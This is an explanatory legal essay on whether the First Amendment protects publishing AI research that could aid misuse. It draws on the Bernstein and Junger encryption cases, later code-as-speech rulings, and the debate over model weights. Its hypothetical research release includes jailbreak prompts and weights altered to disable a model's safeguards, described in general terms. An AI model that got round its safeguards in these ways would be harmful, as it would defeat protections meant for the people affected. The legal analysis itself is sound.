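# Does the First Amendment protect publishing AI research that could aid misuse?

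## The question and the legal ideas it rests on

The First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that ban to the states. In the 1990s two academics, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, used the First Amendment to challenge export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. Many people have since summed up their cases as "code is speech". AI research raises a similar problem. May the government stop, delay or license its publication because some readers could misuse it? Does the answer change when AI companies, journals or conferences, rather than the government, review research before publication?

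The dispute is mostly about capability research, meaning work that measures or explains what an AI system can do, including things useful to an attacker. AI researchers have traditionally published such work freely. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues list the benefits of this openness as wider access, faster progress, reproducible results, and outsiders who catch mistakes. They also describe the risk that the same details can help someone run a cyberattack or copy a powerful system without its safety measures. They add that a laboratory can release a withheld finding later but can't take back a published one. This is the practical case for checking research before publication instead of punishing people afterwards, but American law is much more hostile to checking beforehand.

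### The example release

Take an invented case, the example release. A university researcher tests a widely used AI model and finds that it can break into a well-defended computer network with little human help. She wants other scientists to check the result and developers to fix the problem, so she plans to post four things on a public website:

1. A paper that reports the dangerous capability, how she measured it and how often the model succeeded.
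2. The test code, which sets the model its tasks and scores the results. She posts it as source code, the form in which people write and read a program. A computer runs a translated version, the object code.
3. A set of text prompts that defeat the model's safeguards. Each is a jailbreak, an input or method that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.
4. Modified model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, make up a working AI model. She has altered these so that the safeguards no longer operate.

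She does not want to help criminals, holds no government secrets and has signed no agreement to keep quiet. But she knows that some people who download her files will be criminals.

The four items leave a would-be attacker with very different amounts of work. Someone who reads the paper learns that the attack is possible but still has to carry it out, while someone who copies the weights has a working tool, and the developer cannot repair that copy. The items that leave an attacker less work also tend to look less like ordinary speech. The paper is plainly speech, but nobody reads a file of weights for its ideas. The prompts are an exception because they may be sentences that anyone can read, yet they also work rather like a key.

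### The legal vocabulary

Government can act against the release before or after it appears. A government order or rule that stops speech before publication is a prior restraint. Suppose a neighbourhood newsletter is about to accuse a local builder of cheating his customers. If a judge orders the editor not to print the article, that is a prior restraint. If the newsletter comes out and the builder sues for libel and wins damages, that is a later punishment. The damages may cost the editor a lot of money, but the neighbours will already have read the article.

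In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court adopted a treatise's definition of prior restraints as "administrative and judicial orders forbidding certain communications when issued in advance". The term covers court injunctions and licensing schemes, which forbid publication until an official gives permission. Licensing is the older of the two. Under the English system, which expired in 1695, nobody could lawfully print anything without prior approval from the state or the church, as Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* recounts. American judges presume any prior restraint invalid and rarely make exceptions, mainly because it silences the speaker before anyone has properly decided whether the Constitution protects what she wants to publish.

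Severity does not turn a punishment into a prior restraint. In *Alexander*, the government took a convicted pornography dealer's whole chain of shops and almost $9 million. The Court still classed this as punishment because he remained free to open a new shop the next day. So a long prison sentence for posting the example release would count as later punishment, while a rule that made the researcher wait two weeks for an official's permission would count as a prior restraint. Courts would view the rule with more suspicion than the prison sentence, even though it is milder for her.

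Lawyers also distinguish coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies to an act at all, from protection, which is whether a restriction on that act is unconstitutional. Speeding is not covered because driving fast is not speech, so a driver has no First Amendment argument against a ticket. Shouting political slogans through a megaphone at three in the morning is covered, but it is probably not protected against a quiet-hours rule, because a town may enforce quiet hours.

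Much of the confusion about code and AI comes from using "protected" for both coverage, where the First Amendment limits how the government may regulate something, and protection, where it forbids a particular restriction. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, uses the word to mean coverage. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of ways to restrict dangerous AI, concludes that the Amendment "likely protects model algorithms, but not weights". It also concludes that a system of government approval for AI models would probably survive a First Amendment challenge even if the Amendment did protect their development. "Protect" must mean coverage in that second conclusion, because a restriction that survives has not violated anyone's rights.

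The government cannot decide whether the First Amendment covers an activity by choosing a label for it. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors. The state described her talk therapy as conduct or treatment, but the majority held that the question is whether the law in fact regulates speech in the case at hand. By the same reasoning, a rule that called posting a research paper an "export" or a "deployment" would still be a rule about publishing a paper. A file of model weights, however, is much further from the counsellor's case, because she only talked with her clients and the majority treated the spoken word as perhaps the purest example of speech.

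The First Amendment gives some kinds of speech little protection. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court listed obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct as categories that have long been outside the Amendment's protection. The justices have been reluctant to add to this short list.

When a law restricts speech that falls outside those categories, a court asks what the law is aimed at. A content-based law singles out speech for its subject or message, while a content-neutral law applies regardless of what the speaker says. *Chiles* gives the example of a town ordinance against outdoor fires. The ordinance is content-neutral even when the police use it against a protester who burns a flag, because it would also stop someone burning leaves. An ordinance against burning flags in protest would be content-based. Courts object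 even more strongly to a law that favours one opinion on a subject over another, which lawyers call viewpoint discrimination.

A ban on publishing ways to get around an AI model's safeguards looks content-based, because an official has to read the text to know whether the ban applies. A government lawyer would answer that the ban is aimed at what happens when someone types the text into a model, which has nothing to do with ideas. How far a court accepts that answer matters a great deal, because whether a law is content-based usually determines how strictly the court will test it.

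Content-based laws face strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would achieve it. Content-neutral laws normally face intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Laws that restrict only the unprotected categories of speech get rational-basis review, the most lenient of the three tests, which a law passes if anyone can think of a sensible reason for it. For laws that mainly regulate conduct and burden speech as a side effect, judges have sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny and sometimes, the Congressional Research Service notes, something close to rational-basis review.

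A city that bans all posters from its lampposts to keep the streets tidy will probably pass the intermediate test. If it bans only election posters, it will almost certainly fail the strict test, because it would have to explain why election posters make more mess than concert posters and why it could not limit the number on each lamppost instead.

The choice of test can decide a case, as *Free Speech Coalition* shows. The Texas law in that case requires many pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the requirement by six votes to three. Filtering software might have worked as well or better, but under intermediate scrutiny Texas did not have to choose the least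 restrictive method. The researcher's lawyers would want strict scrutiny because it would let them argue that the government could have patched the vulnerable networks, or delayed only the prompts, without restricting the paper.

A rule can also have a chilling effect, which means that people withhold lawful speech for fear of the rule or its enforcement. For example, a colleague who hears that prosecutors have charged the researcher might leave a lawful table of results out of his own paper. In *Alexander*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that cautious booksellers would remove borderline books from their shelves because a court might later find them obscene and take the shop. The Court still rejected the First Amendment challenge, so proof of a chilling effect does not by itself win a case.

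Finally, a First Amendment claim requires state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. A town clerk who removes a leaflet from a public board at the town hall because he dislikes its message may well violate the First Amendment, but a shop manager who takes the same leaflet off the shop's community noticeboard does not. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court used grocery-store noticeboards and comedy clubs' open-mic nights as examples of such private forums. The majority added that a government licence, a government contract or heavy regulation does not turn a private body into a state actor. A private body does count as one if it performs a function traditionally reserved to government alone, but very few functions qualify. The researcher's employer also matters. An order from a university review office could raise a constitutional question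 at a state university, which is part of government, but not at a private one.

### Three forms of publication norm

A publication norm is a shared rule on what AI research people publish, when, and in how much detail. If the website refuses to host the researcher's modified weights, the practical result for her is the same whatever the reason, but her legal position depends on whether the website was following a private rule, a private rule backed by the government, or a legal duty.

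The website may have a policy against such files. Many norms are private like this, and they need not be all-or-nothing. Wasil and colleagues describe laboratories that release a model in stages, restrict what users can do with it, or share a finding only with screened applicants or trusted safety researchers. They recommend that each laboratory set up a review board for catastrophic risks and have its staff complete a questionnaire before they publish. Private restraint can have large effects without any law behind it. Mark and Scher recount that in 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues began to withhold papers on nuclear fission, including one with measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. The researcher has no First Amendment claim against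 a purely private refusal. The website is exercising its own editorial judgement, and she can look for another host.

Now suppose that an official telephoned the website first. Government may hold opinions about AI research and may press them hard. It may not threaten. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the line that judges draw between attempts to convince and attempts to coerce, and the signs they look for:

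- the official's choice of words and tone;
- the official's regulatory power over the listener;
- whether the listener took the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

The distinction between a threat and advice rests on the principle that officials may not use a private party to suppress speech they could not lawfully suppress themselves. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* traces this principle to a 1963 case about book distributors. If the official's call to the website was a threat, the researcher may have a claim against the official, even though it was the website that turned her down. If the call was only advice, her position is the same as if the website had refused under its own rule. She may find it hard to learn which it was, since she was not on the call.

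In the remaining version, a statute or regulation forbids the website from hosting the weights. Mark and Scher examine two duties that Congress might create. Under approval regulation, which they model on the licensing of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, a developer would have to show that a model is safe before training it, releasing its weights or letting customers use it over the internet. Under research classification, federal agencies could declare certain AI findings secret, even those made outside government, and anyone who published them would face penalties like those for leaking state secrets. Their precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which replaced the voluntary restraint of Szilard's generation with government secrecy.

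When the law imposes a duty, nobody can dispute that the government is responsible, so the argument is about coverage, content and timing. Mark and Scher favour both approval regulation and classification, but expect them to fare differently in court. Approval regulation would bar the researcher from releasing her model's weights until an agency cleared them, and they think judges would probably allow it. Classification would bar her from publishing her paper, and they expect judges to presume it unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

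## What Bernstein and Junger decided

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects card payments and private emails, but foreign armies and drug smugglers can also use it to make their messages harder for American intelligence agencies to read. In the 1990s the US government therefore controlled the export of encryption software, including source code. Exporting it generally required a licence, and posting it on the internet usually counted as export.

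### Snuffle and the licence rules

Daniel Bernstein ran into these controls as a doctoral student at Berkeley, as Judge Betty Fletcher recounts in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the appeal ruling in his case. He had invented an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted other cryptographers to see it. He described it in a paper with equations and in source code, and later in English instructions that restated the source code almost word for word. He made his first request to the State Department in June 1992, according to his list of the case papers, *Documents in chronological order*. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export the paper, the source code or the instructions. In June 1995, four months after he sued, it conceded that it did not restrict the paper, but it still claimed control over the source code and the instructions.

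Bernstein meant Snuffle partly as a political argument. The rules restricted encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn a piece of data into a short output from which nobody can work back to the original. He thought this distinction absurd because a programmer could easily build encryption out of any of several hash functions that were already public, and Snuffle showed how. McCullagh (2003), in *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*, calls it "a simple encryption program", but its source code, which filled fewer than four printed pages, left out the hash function. A user had to add one and compile the result before Snuffle could encrypt anything.

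In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Bernstein then extended his lawsuit to Commerce's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on exporting civilian technology that also has military uses. The EAR exempted software that was publicly available or came from fundamental research, unless it was encryption software. A programmer could export a printed book of encryption source code without a licence but needed one to export the same text on a floppy disk. The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that a scanner could easily read.

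Officials decided each licence application by asking whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave them no more specific test. They had 90 days to decide the application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department, which had to answer only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision.

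### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

The trial judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled for Bernstein against the State Department's rules in 1996 and against the EAR in 1997. *Bernstein wins, sort of* (Brockmeier, 2003) quotes an early ruling in which she saw no meaningful difference between a computer language and German or French, and wrote that "source code is speech". The popular summary of the case closely follows her words. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, where two of three judges upheld her decision on narrower grounds.

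Bernstein had brought a facial challenge, which attacks the rules as a whole rather than only their use against one party. To allow it, Fletcher had to find that the rules gave officials real power to suppress speech they disliked and were closely enough connected to expression. The second point was harder, so most of her opinion is about source code.

Fletcher started from the premise that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT, had given the court the example of square roots. The definition of a square root doesn't explain how to find one, but an ancient method does: guess, divide the number by your guess, average the two, and repeat. To find the square root of 10, you might guess 3, divide 10 by 3 to get 3.33, and average the two to get 3.17, which is already close. Abelson then wrote the same method as a short computer program. Programmers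 use code to set out such methods precisely, and Fletcher compared their code to a mathematician's equations or an economist's graphs. It made no difference that Bernstein could have used ordinary English. Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations, she pointed out, but that would not entitle officials to vet economics papers that contain them.

This premise depended on evidence about one field. Bernstein lists thirteen people, besides himself and one of his lawyers, who filed statements for him on a single day in July 1996. They included Abelson, several well-known cryptographers and programmers, and Peter Junger. The government offered nothing to rebut the claim that cryptographers often use source code to communicate. Fletcher's conclusion was therefore about encryption source code "as employed by those in the field of cryptography". A researcher who wanted the same treatment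 for another kind of file would have to show that people in her field read and discuss such files.

The government's main reply was that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a machine without conveying information to the user. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until someone compiles it into object code. This answer is rather weak, since compiling may take only a few keystrokes. She also answered that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" cannot cancel the protection that expression would otherwise have. She observed that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give officials unlimited power to censor speech. People already instruct AI models in ordinary sentences.

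The government also argued that the EAR were a general law that happened to affect some speech, like a building permit requirement. A city could misuse building permits by refusing one to a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, but it would rarely have the chance. Export officials handled scientific writing routinely, so Fletcher treated the EAR as a direct burden on expression. All three judges agreed that the government's purpose was irrelevant at this stage, because a licensing scheme can work as censorship even if nobody designed it to suppress ideas.

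Having found that source code was expression, Fletcher held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The test of "national security and foreign policy interests" hardly limited officials, and their promise to act in good faith did not fix that. The scheme also lacked safeguards that the Supreme Court had required in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. Officials could avoid the 90-day limit by referring an application to the President, and an applicant who was refused could not go to court. The ruling also covered the English instructions, because they were a translation of the source code and even closer to ordinary speech.

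### What the majority left open, and the dissent

Fletcher stressed how narrow her decision was. "We do not hold that all software is expressive," she wrote. "Much of it surely is not." She did not decide whether the rules were content-based, so she never chose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. She also did not have to weigh a claim of imminent danger to the country, because the government made no such claim about Snuffle. Her opinion would therefore be little help to a researcher if the government claimed, with evidence, that publishing the research would cause a catastrophe.

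In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code. Snuffle contained none, and nobody had submitted evidence that cryptographers use object code to express ideas. The outcome can mislead on this point because the court left in place Patel's order, which had declared the licence rules invalid for encryption software and related devices and technology in general. The court did so only because the rules were so intertwined that the judges would have had to rewrite them sentence by sentence to save the valid parts.

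Judge Myron Bright's support for the majority was also qualified. He joined Fletcher's opinion but added a short note accepting that source code also serves to control computers, and that the First Amendment does not protect it in that role. He suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He agreed that academics such as Bernstein sometimes use source code to explain their ideas, but he thought encryption source code was "more like conduct than speech". In his view, most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret, not discuss the code. The rules covered encryption hardware as well as software but did not restrict printed articles, which suggested to him that the government wanted to control working tools, not ideas. He would have rejected the facial challenge and sent the case back so that Bernstein could argue that the rules were unconstitutional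 as applied to him. Fletcher replied that the dissent had no evidence for its view of how people usually use source code.

Nelson's point about print is somewhat persuasive, since a government that wanted to suppress cryptographic ideas would be unlikely to have exempted books. But the exemption also makes the controls look ineffective, because anyone abroad could have typed in Snuffle from four printed pages.

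A federal trial court in Washington, DC, had already considered this difference between printed code and code on disk in *Karn v. Department of State* (1996). The State Department had allowed Philip Karn, an engineer, to export a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it, but not a disk containing the same code. The court upheld the restriction without deciding whether source code is speech, as Moerke (2000) explains in *Free Speech to a Machine*. A court can skip that question if it thinks the restriction would be valid either way. Moerke argued that encryption source code is not speech but might deserve some First Amendment protection because it lets people speak privately.

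### Junger's appeal

Peter Junger taught law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In his original complaint, hosted by the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation as *Peter D. Junger Complaint*, he objected that the government defined "export" too vaguely for him to teach encryption safely to any class with foreign students. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify his material, and it replied that the licence rules covered four of his five programs. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, including its encryption code, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the controlled software.

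Junger did not apply for a licence. He brought a facial challenge, and in 1998 Judge James Gwin rejected it, mainly because he considered encryption source code "inherently functional". Nelson quoted this decision at length in his *Bernstein* dissent.

Chief Judge Boyce Martin, writing for the Sixth Circuit in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), reversed the district court. He reasoned that programmers use source code to communicate, just as musicians use scores that most people cannot read. The Supreme Court had already described Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse as "unquestionably shielded", so expression need not be easy for the public to understand. He concluded that source code "is protected by the First Amendment".

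"Protected" here means covered by the First Amendment. Martin said that courts should consider what source code does when they examine the government's reasons for a restriction, not when they decide whether the First Amendment applies. He described the intermediate test, which requires the government to show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them. He said national security can outweigh the interest in free speech, but he did not apply the test because the evidence did not settle whether national security should prevail and the government had changed its rules since the oral argument. He sent the case back to Gwin, who first had to decide whether Junger could bring a facial challenge to the new rules.

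Martin's holding has no exception for source code that nobody reads. Fromer (2001) criticised it as too sweeping in *Constitutional Law*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*. She preferred a test the Supreme Court uses for symbolic acts such as displaying an altered flag: the speaker must intend a particular message, and the audience must be likely to understand it. She thought Junger's programs would pass because he wrote them for students to read and because people who merely wanted to encrypt something had easier programs to choose from. Code that a website sends to a browser to run automatically would fail. Her approach would keep much ordinary software regulation out of First Amendment litigation. But it would also make a file's protection depend on who is likely to download it, which an author may find hard to predict.

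Suppose a law forbade the researcher in the example release to post her test code without a licence. *Junger* supports her claim that the First Amendment applies to source code, but she and the government would still have to argue about how dangerous the code is and whether the law reduces the danger. If a court accepted Fletcher's reasoning in *Bernstein*, she could win without that argument, provided that the law gave officials unlimited discretion, set no deadline for their decision and gave her no way to challenge it in court. Congress could try to fix those defects by writing a more careful law.

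### How both cases ended

Bernstein's 1999 victory never took effect. The Ninth Circuit had suspended Patel's injunction during the appeal. In May 1999 the Department of Justice announced that the export rules would stay fully in force until the court issued its mandate, the formal step that makes an appeal ruling operative. The government then asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of judges. On 30 September 1999 Chief Judge Hug granted it in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), a two-sentence order that also withdrew Fletcher's opinion. Courts don't have to follow her reasoning, though lawyers can still cite it for whatever persuasive value it has.

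The rehearing never took place. On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department issued new rules that let people publish encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government. Twelve days later the larger panel returned the case to the original three judges, as Bernstein's lawyer Cindy Cohn reported in *Bernstein case remanded to panel* (2000). Both sides advised the three judges to send it back to Patel, and they did so in April.

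Bernstein did not think the new rules had solved the problem. By August 2002 he was representing himself, and in *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2002) he wrote that the exception did not cover seven things he wanted to do. For example, he could not freely work on code with a colleague at a conference, because he had to notify the government. He also still needed a licence to publish certain programs in assembly language, which is much closer to object code than C is. He argued that a rule aimed at useful instructions is content-based, because the usefulness of a text is part of its content. The government replied that the rules were neutral because they concerned the use of the instructions to encrypt data. The same disagreement would arise over a ban on publishing jailbreaks.

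Patel never ruled on whether the new rules were constitutional. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer, Anthony Coppolino, told her that officials did not want to be notified whenever researchers working together at a conference altered an algorithm, and that publishers of assembly-language programs did not need licences. Patel relied on these assurances when she dismissed the case in 2003. In his press release of 15 October that year, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein quotes her as saying that he could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement".

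Accounts of the dismissal differ. According to *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of civil-rights lawsuits, Patel gave judgment for the government on 8 July because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. Brockmeier dates the standing decision to 28 July and reports a further dismissal in October. According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the case was not ripe, meaning it was not yet concrete enough for a court to decide. On any of these accounts, Bernstein formally lost and the new rules stayed in force.

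He had still gained a good deal in practice. McCullagh reports that people credited his lawsuit and two similar ones with forcing the government to cut back its controls drastically. But the government avoided a binding ruling against it. The legal blog post *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) attributes this to a strategy of relaxing the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down and promising not to prosecute.

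Junger's case went back to the trial court in Ohio, and the Sixth Circuit never ruled on whether the licence rules were constitutional. After Bernstein's case ended, Junger complained in a comment carried by the news site LinuxSecurity that officials could get such cases dismissed as moot by saying they did not intend to enforce the law as written. He also noted the irony that his own appeal was now the leading authority that programs are speech, even though he had lost in the trial court and Bernstein had won twice.

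*Junger* binds only federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, the states of the Sixth Circuit, and only on the point that the First Amendment covers source code. It did not decide whether any restriction on source code is valid, or whether the First Amendment covers object code. Judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it, and other appeals courts have since examined the status of code, including the Second Circuit in *Corley* (2001) and the Third Circuit in 2026.

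## Which parts of a research release count as speech

The Sixth Circuit in *Junger* treated all source code as speech, whoever reads it. A year later the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, asked whom the programmer is addressing. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios had sued a man who posted a program that unlocks the encryption on DVDs, in both source code and object code. They relied on a federal copyright statute that bans the distribution of such tools, and he replied that the First Amendment protected his code. As Judge Krause recounts in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a later ruling about files for printing guns, the Second Circuit distinguished three audiences:

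- A computer. Commands to a machine are never speech, even though they are communication of a sort.
- A user of the program. The First Amendment covers what the program conveys to her only if it engages her mind or will. A click that sets the program running is not enough.
- Another programmer. The First Amendment covers code that tells a programmer something, and the judges included object code because a skilled person can get information from it.

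The man who posted the DVD program lost, even though the judges accepted that his code conveyed information to other programmers. They applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the statute because it targeted the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a disc.

A file on a public website reaches all of these audiences at once. Some visitors will read it, and others will only run it. Under the Second Circuit's approach, the First Amendment seems to cover a file if even one competent person can read it, so the approach excludes little that a researcher would want to publish. It is less favorable to the researcher at the next stage, when the court lets the government regulate what the file makes a machine do.

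### Kerr's padlock

The Sixth Circuit treated source code as speech because it is an expressive way to exchange ideas about computer programming. Orin Kerr, a law professor, objected in 2000 that everything is expressive in that sense, and he thought the courts were counting far too much as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, quotes Kerr's example of a newly designed padlock. The inventor could write a book about how it works, but you would learn more by taking one apart. By the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, the padlock is therefore speech, and so is a bank robbery, because it teaches onlookers how to rob a bank. If a thing counts as speech whenever people can learn about it by examining it, nothing is merely conduct.

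This is a serious objection to Chief Judge Martin's reasoning in *Junger*, but it does less damage to the evidence in *Bernstein*. The short square-root program that Harold Abelson showed the court sets out a mathematical method that a reader could follow with a pencil, in another programming language or on another machine, whereas a padlock teaches you only about padlocks. Kerr's objection is therefore a good reason to ask whether each item in a research release gives a reader an idea or only the chance to inspect the item itself.

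### The Third Circuit's ruling on printable guns

In February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, adopted Kerr's objection and based a new test on it. The case involved Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue unless the company stopped publishing the files for use by the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey digital instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts, unless the recipient is a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. The company and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, argued that all computer code is speech.

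Krause, writing for the court, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but refused to assume that it does. Whoever claims coverage must show that the use of the code which the law restricts communicates ideas. "Purely functional code", with no expressive purpose, use or intent, falls outside the Amendment altogether. To tell which code is which, a judge should look at:

- the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code;
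- how its writer or user actually works with it;
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- whether it serves to perform a task, to express an idea, or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

She did not rank these factors or explain how many of them a file must satisfy.

Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of source code to a musical score. She reasoned that playing or writing music is always expressive, whereas code can make something quite inexpressive happen. She added that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware are not unconstitutional merely because they restrict what programmers may write, and that the First Amendment does not absolutely shield manufacturers whose products cause damage because of defective code. The government is likely to cite these remarks in any brief about AI, but Krause did not say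 that virus code is never speech. Most of her factors would favor a lecturer who hands out an old virus with commentary on every line.

The plaintiffs' simpler argument was that their files contain information, and information is speech. They cited two Supreme Court cases. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down a state law that barred pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing data to certain buyers, and remarked that creating and disseminating information is speech. Krause reasoned that the decision did not depend on this remark, because the Court had assumed that the data were a mere commodity and the state lost for trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. But she acknowledged in a footnote that the justices had seen a strong argument for treating the data as speech.

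*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) concerned a secretly recorded telephone call between union leaders about their bargaining strategy. The Supreme Court held that a ban on disclosing the recording regulated pure speech, because people share such a recording to let others know what was said, as they do when they hand out a pamphlet. Krause concluded that the decision depended on this purpose, and that the call was itself a conversation about a public issue. Information in general is not necessarily shared for that purpose or part of such a conversation.

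Her own comparison was with aeronautical charts. Courts have treated these as technical products, like a compass, but have treated a book about mushrooms as thought and expression. The distinction is blurred because many readers use books as tools too. The people who sued over the mushroom book had relied on it to decide what to eat and had fallen seriously ill. AI researchers publish many things that fall between the chart and the book, such as datasets and tables of scores, and a broad reading of *Sorrell* would have covered them all without argument.

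The complaint failed for two reasons. First, the plaintiffs had not explained which of their files the New Jersey law banned. They listed file formats without saying which ones were designs for a printer, and described some items only as files "concerning" a particular gun. Such a file might contain the Liberator's history, which the law does not ban. Second, the plaintiffs asserted that all the banned files had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", but gave no details. The trial judge had told them what was missing and offered them a chance to add it, but they declined. As a result, the Third Circuit never decided whether designs for a printable gun are speech.

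Krause's approach is closer to *Bernstein* than the outcome suggests. Judge Fletcher's conclusion also rested on evidence of how people in one field use code, and Krause pointed to that evidence when she described the case. Krause's ruling requires every plaintiff to set out at the start what Bernstein's lawyers chose to prove.

### The split with Junger and the petition to the Supreme Court

On 10 August 2026 the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey, and whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates "without more" or only when the plaintiff can point to further signs of expressiveness.

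The plaintiffs say the disagreement is about when a court should consider what the code does. Under *Junger*, a court first accepts that the First Amendment applies to source code, then considers what the code does when it examines the government's reasons. The Third Circuit's rule lets a court cite what the code does as a reason to require proof before the Amendment applies at all. This difference decided the case, because New Jersey never had to justify its law. Defense Distributed also argues that plaintiffs must now supply something close to expert testimony before anyone has gathered evidence. Within about two weeks, a federal trial judge in Florida had adopted the Third Circuit's five factors in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* and refused temporary relief because the plaintiff had not supplied the facts to apply them.

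The courts do conflict, since Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's reasoning by name, but the conflict is narrower than the petition suggests. She too would cover code that conveys ideas to people. The courts differ over who must show that it does, and when. The petition also describes a consensus that includes the appeals court in Washington, DC, but in the 2022 case it cites, *Green v. Department of Justice*, the government had conceded that the First Amendment applied. The plaintiffs also refused to improve their complaint, and the justices may not want to settle the status of code in a case where nobody has established which files the state banned.

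New Jersey at first waived its right to respond in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, according to the Supreme Court's docket page (No. 26-184, 2026). On 24 September the Court asked it to respond anyway, which suggests that at least one justice wanted a closer look. The state filed its opposition on 25 November. The docket showed no later entry as of 2 December, so the justices had not yet decided whether to hear the case. Until they do, the law depends on where a researcher sues. In Cleveland she can rely on *Junger* for her source code, while in Philadelphia she has to describe who reads it and why.

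### What Chiles adds

The Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, the case of the Colorado counsellor, on 31 March 2026, less than seven weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling. Her words had a function, because clients came to her wanting to change something about themselves. The majority still treated her words as speech, and sent the case back because the lower courts had reviewed the law too leniently.

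Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, allowed governments two ways to argue that they restrict speech only as a side effect of regulating conduct. They can show that the speech is closely tied to something separately unlawful, as with an offer to sell contraband, or that they restrict an expressive act for reasons unrelated to its message, as with a ban on all outdoor fires. Colorado could show neither, since the counsellor's clients wanted to do something legal and the state had restricted her speech because of its message.

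The consequences of *Chiles* are less clear for code than for a research paper, because the majority did not discuss code. The counsellor's words also worked only if a client listened, understood and made up his mind, while a compiled program can work without persuading anybody. A court could follow *Chiles* and still agree with the Second Circuit that commands to a machine are not speech.

Justice Kagan joined the majority but wrote separately, with Justice Sotomayor, about laws that single out a subject without taking sides on it. She thought Colorado's law was an easy case because it let counsellors express one view but not the other. She noted that the Court has sometimes relaxed its scrutiny of content-based laws when there was no realistic possibility that officials were suppressing ideas, as in a recent trademark case. A ban on publishing any working jailbreak might qualify for this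 relaxed scrutiny, but a ban on reporting that a company's safeguards fail would not if people were still free to report that they work.

### The argument over weights

In early 2024, the federal government asked for comments on AI models whose weights anyone can download. A group of digital-rights organisations and academics, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, warned that export controls on publishing weights might raise First Amendment problems, citing the source-code cases. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote his article in reply.

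Rozenshtein compares the source code for a tiny model with the model's weights. Anyone with a basic knowledge of the programming language can soon follow the code. The weights are a list of numbers, and even an expert learns nothing from them without running the model or analysing it by computer. A real model has billions of them. Rozenshtein argues that researchers send one another weights so that a computer can use them, not to explain their ideas. He considers whether weights might count as scientific data, like the raw readings from a seismograph, but answers that people mainly use them as part of a computer's instructions, not as a description of the world.

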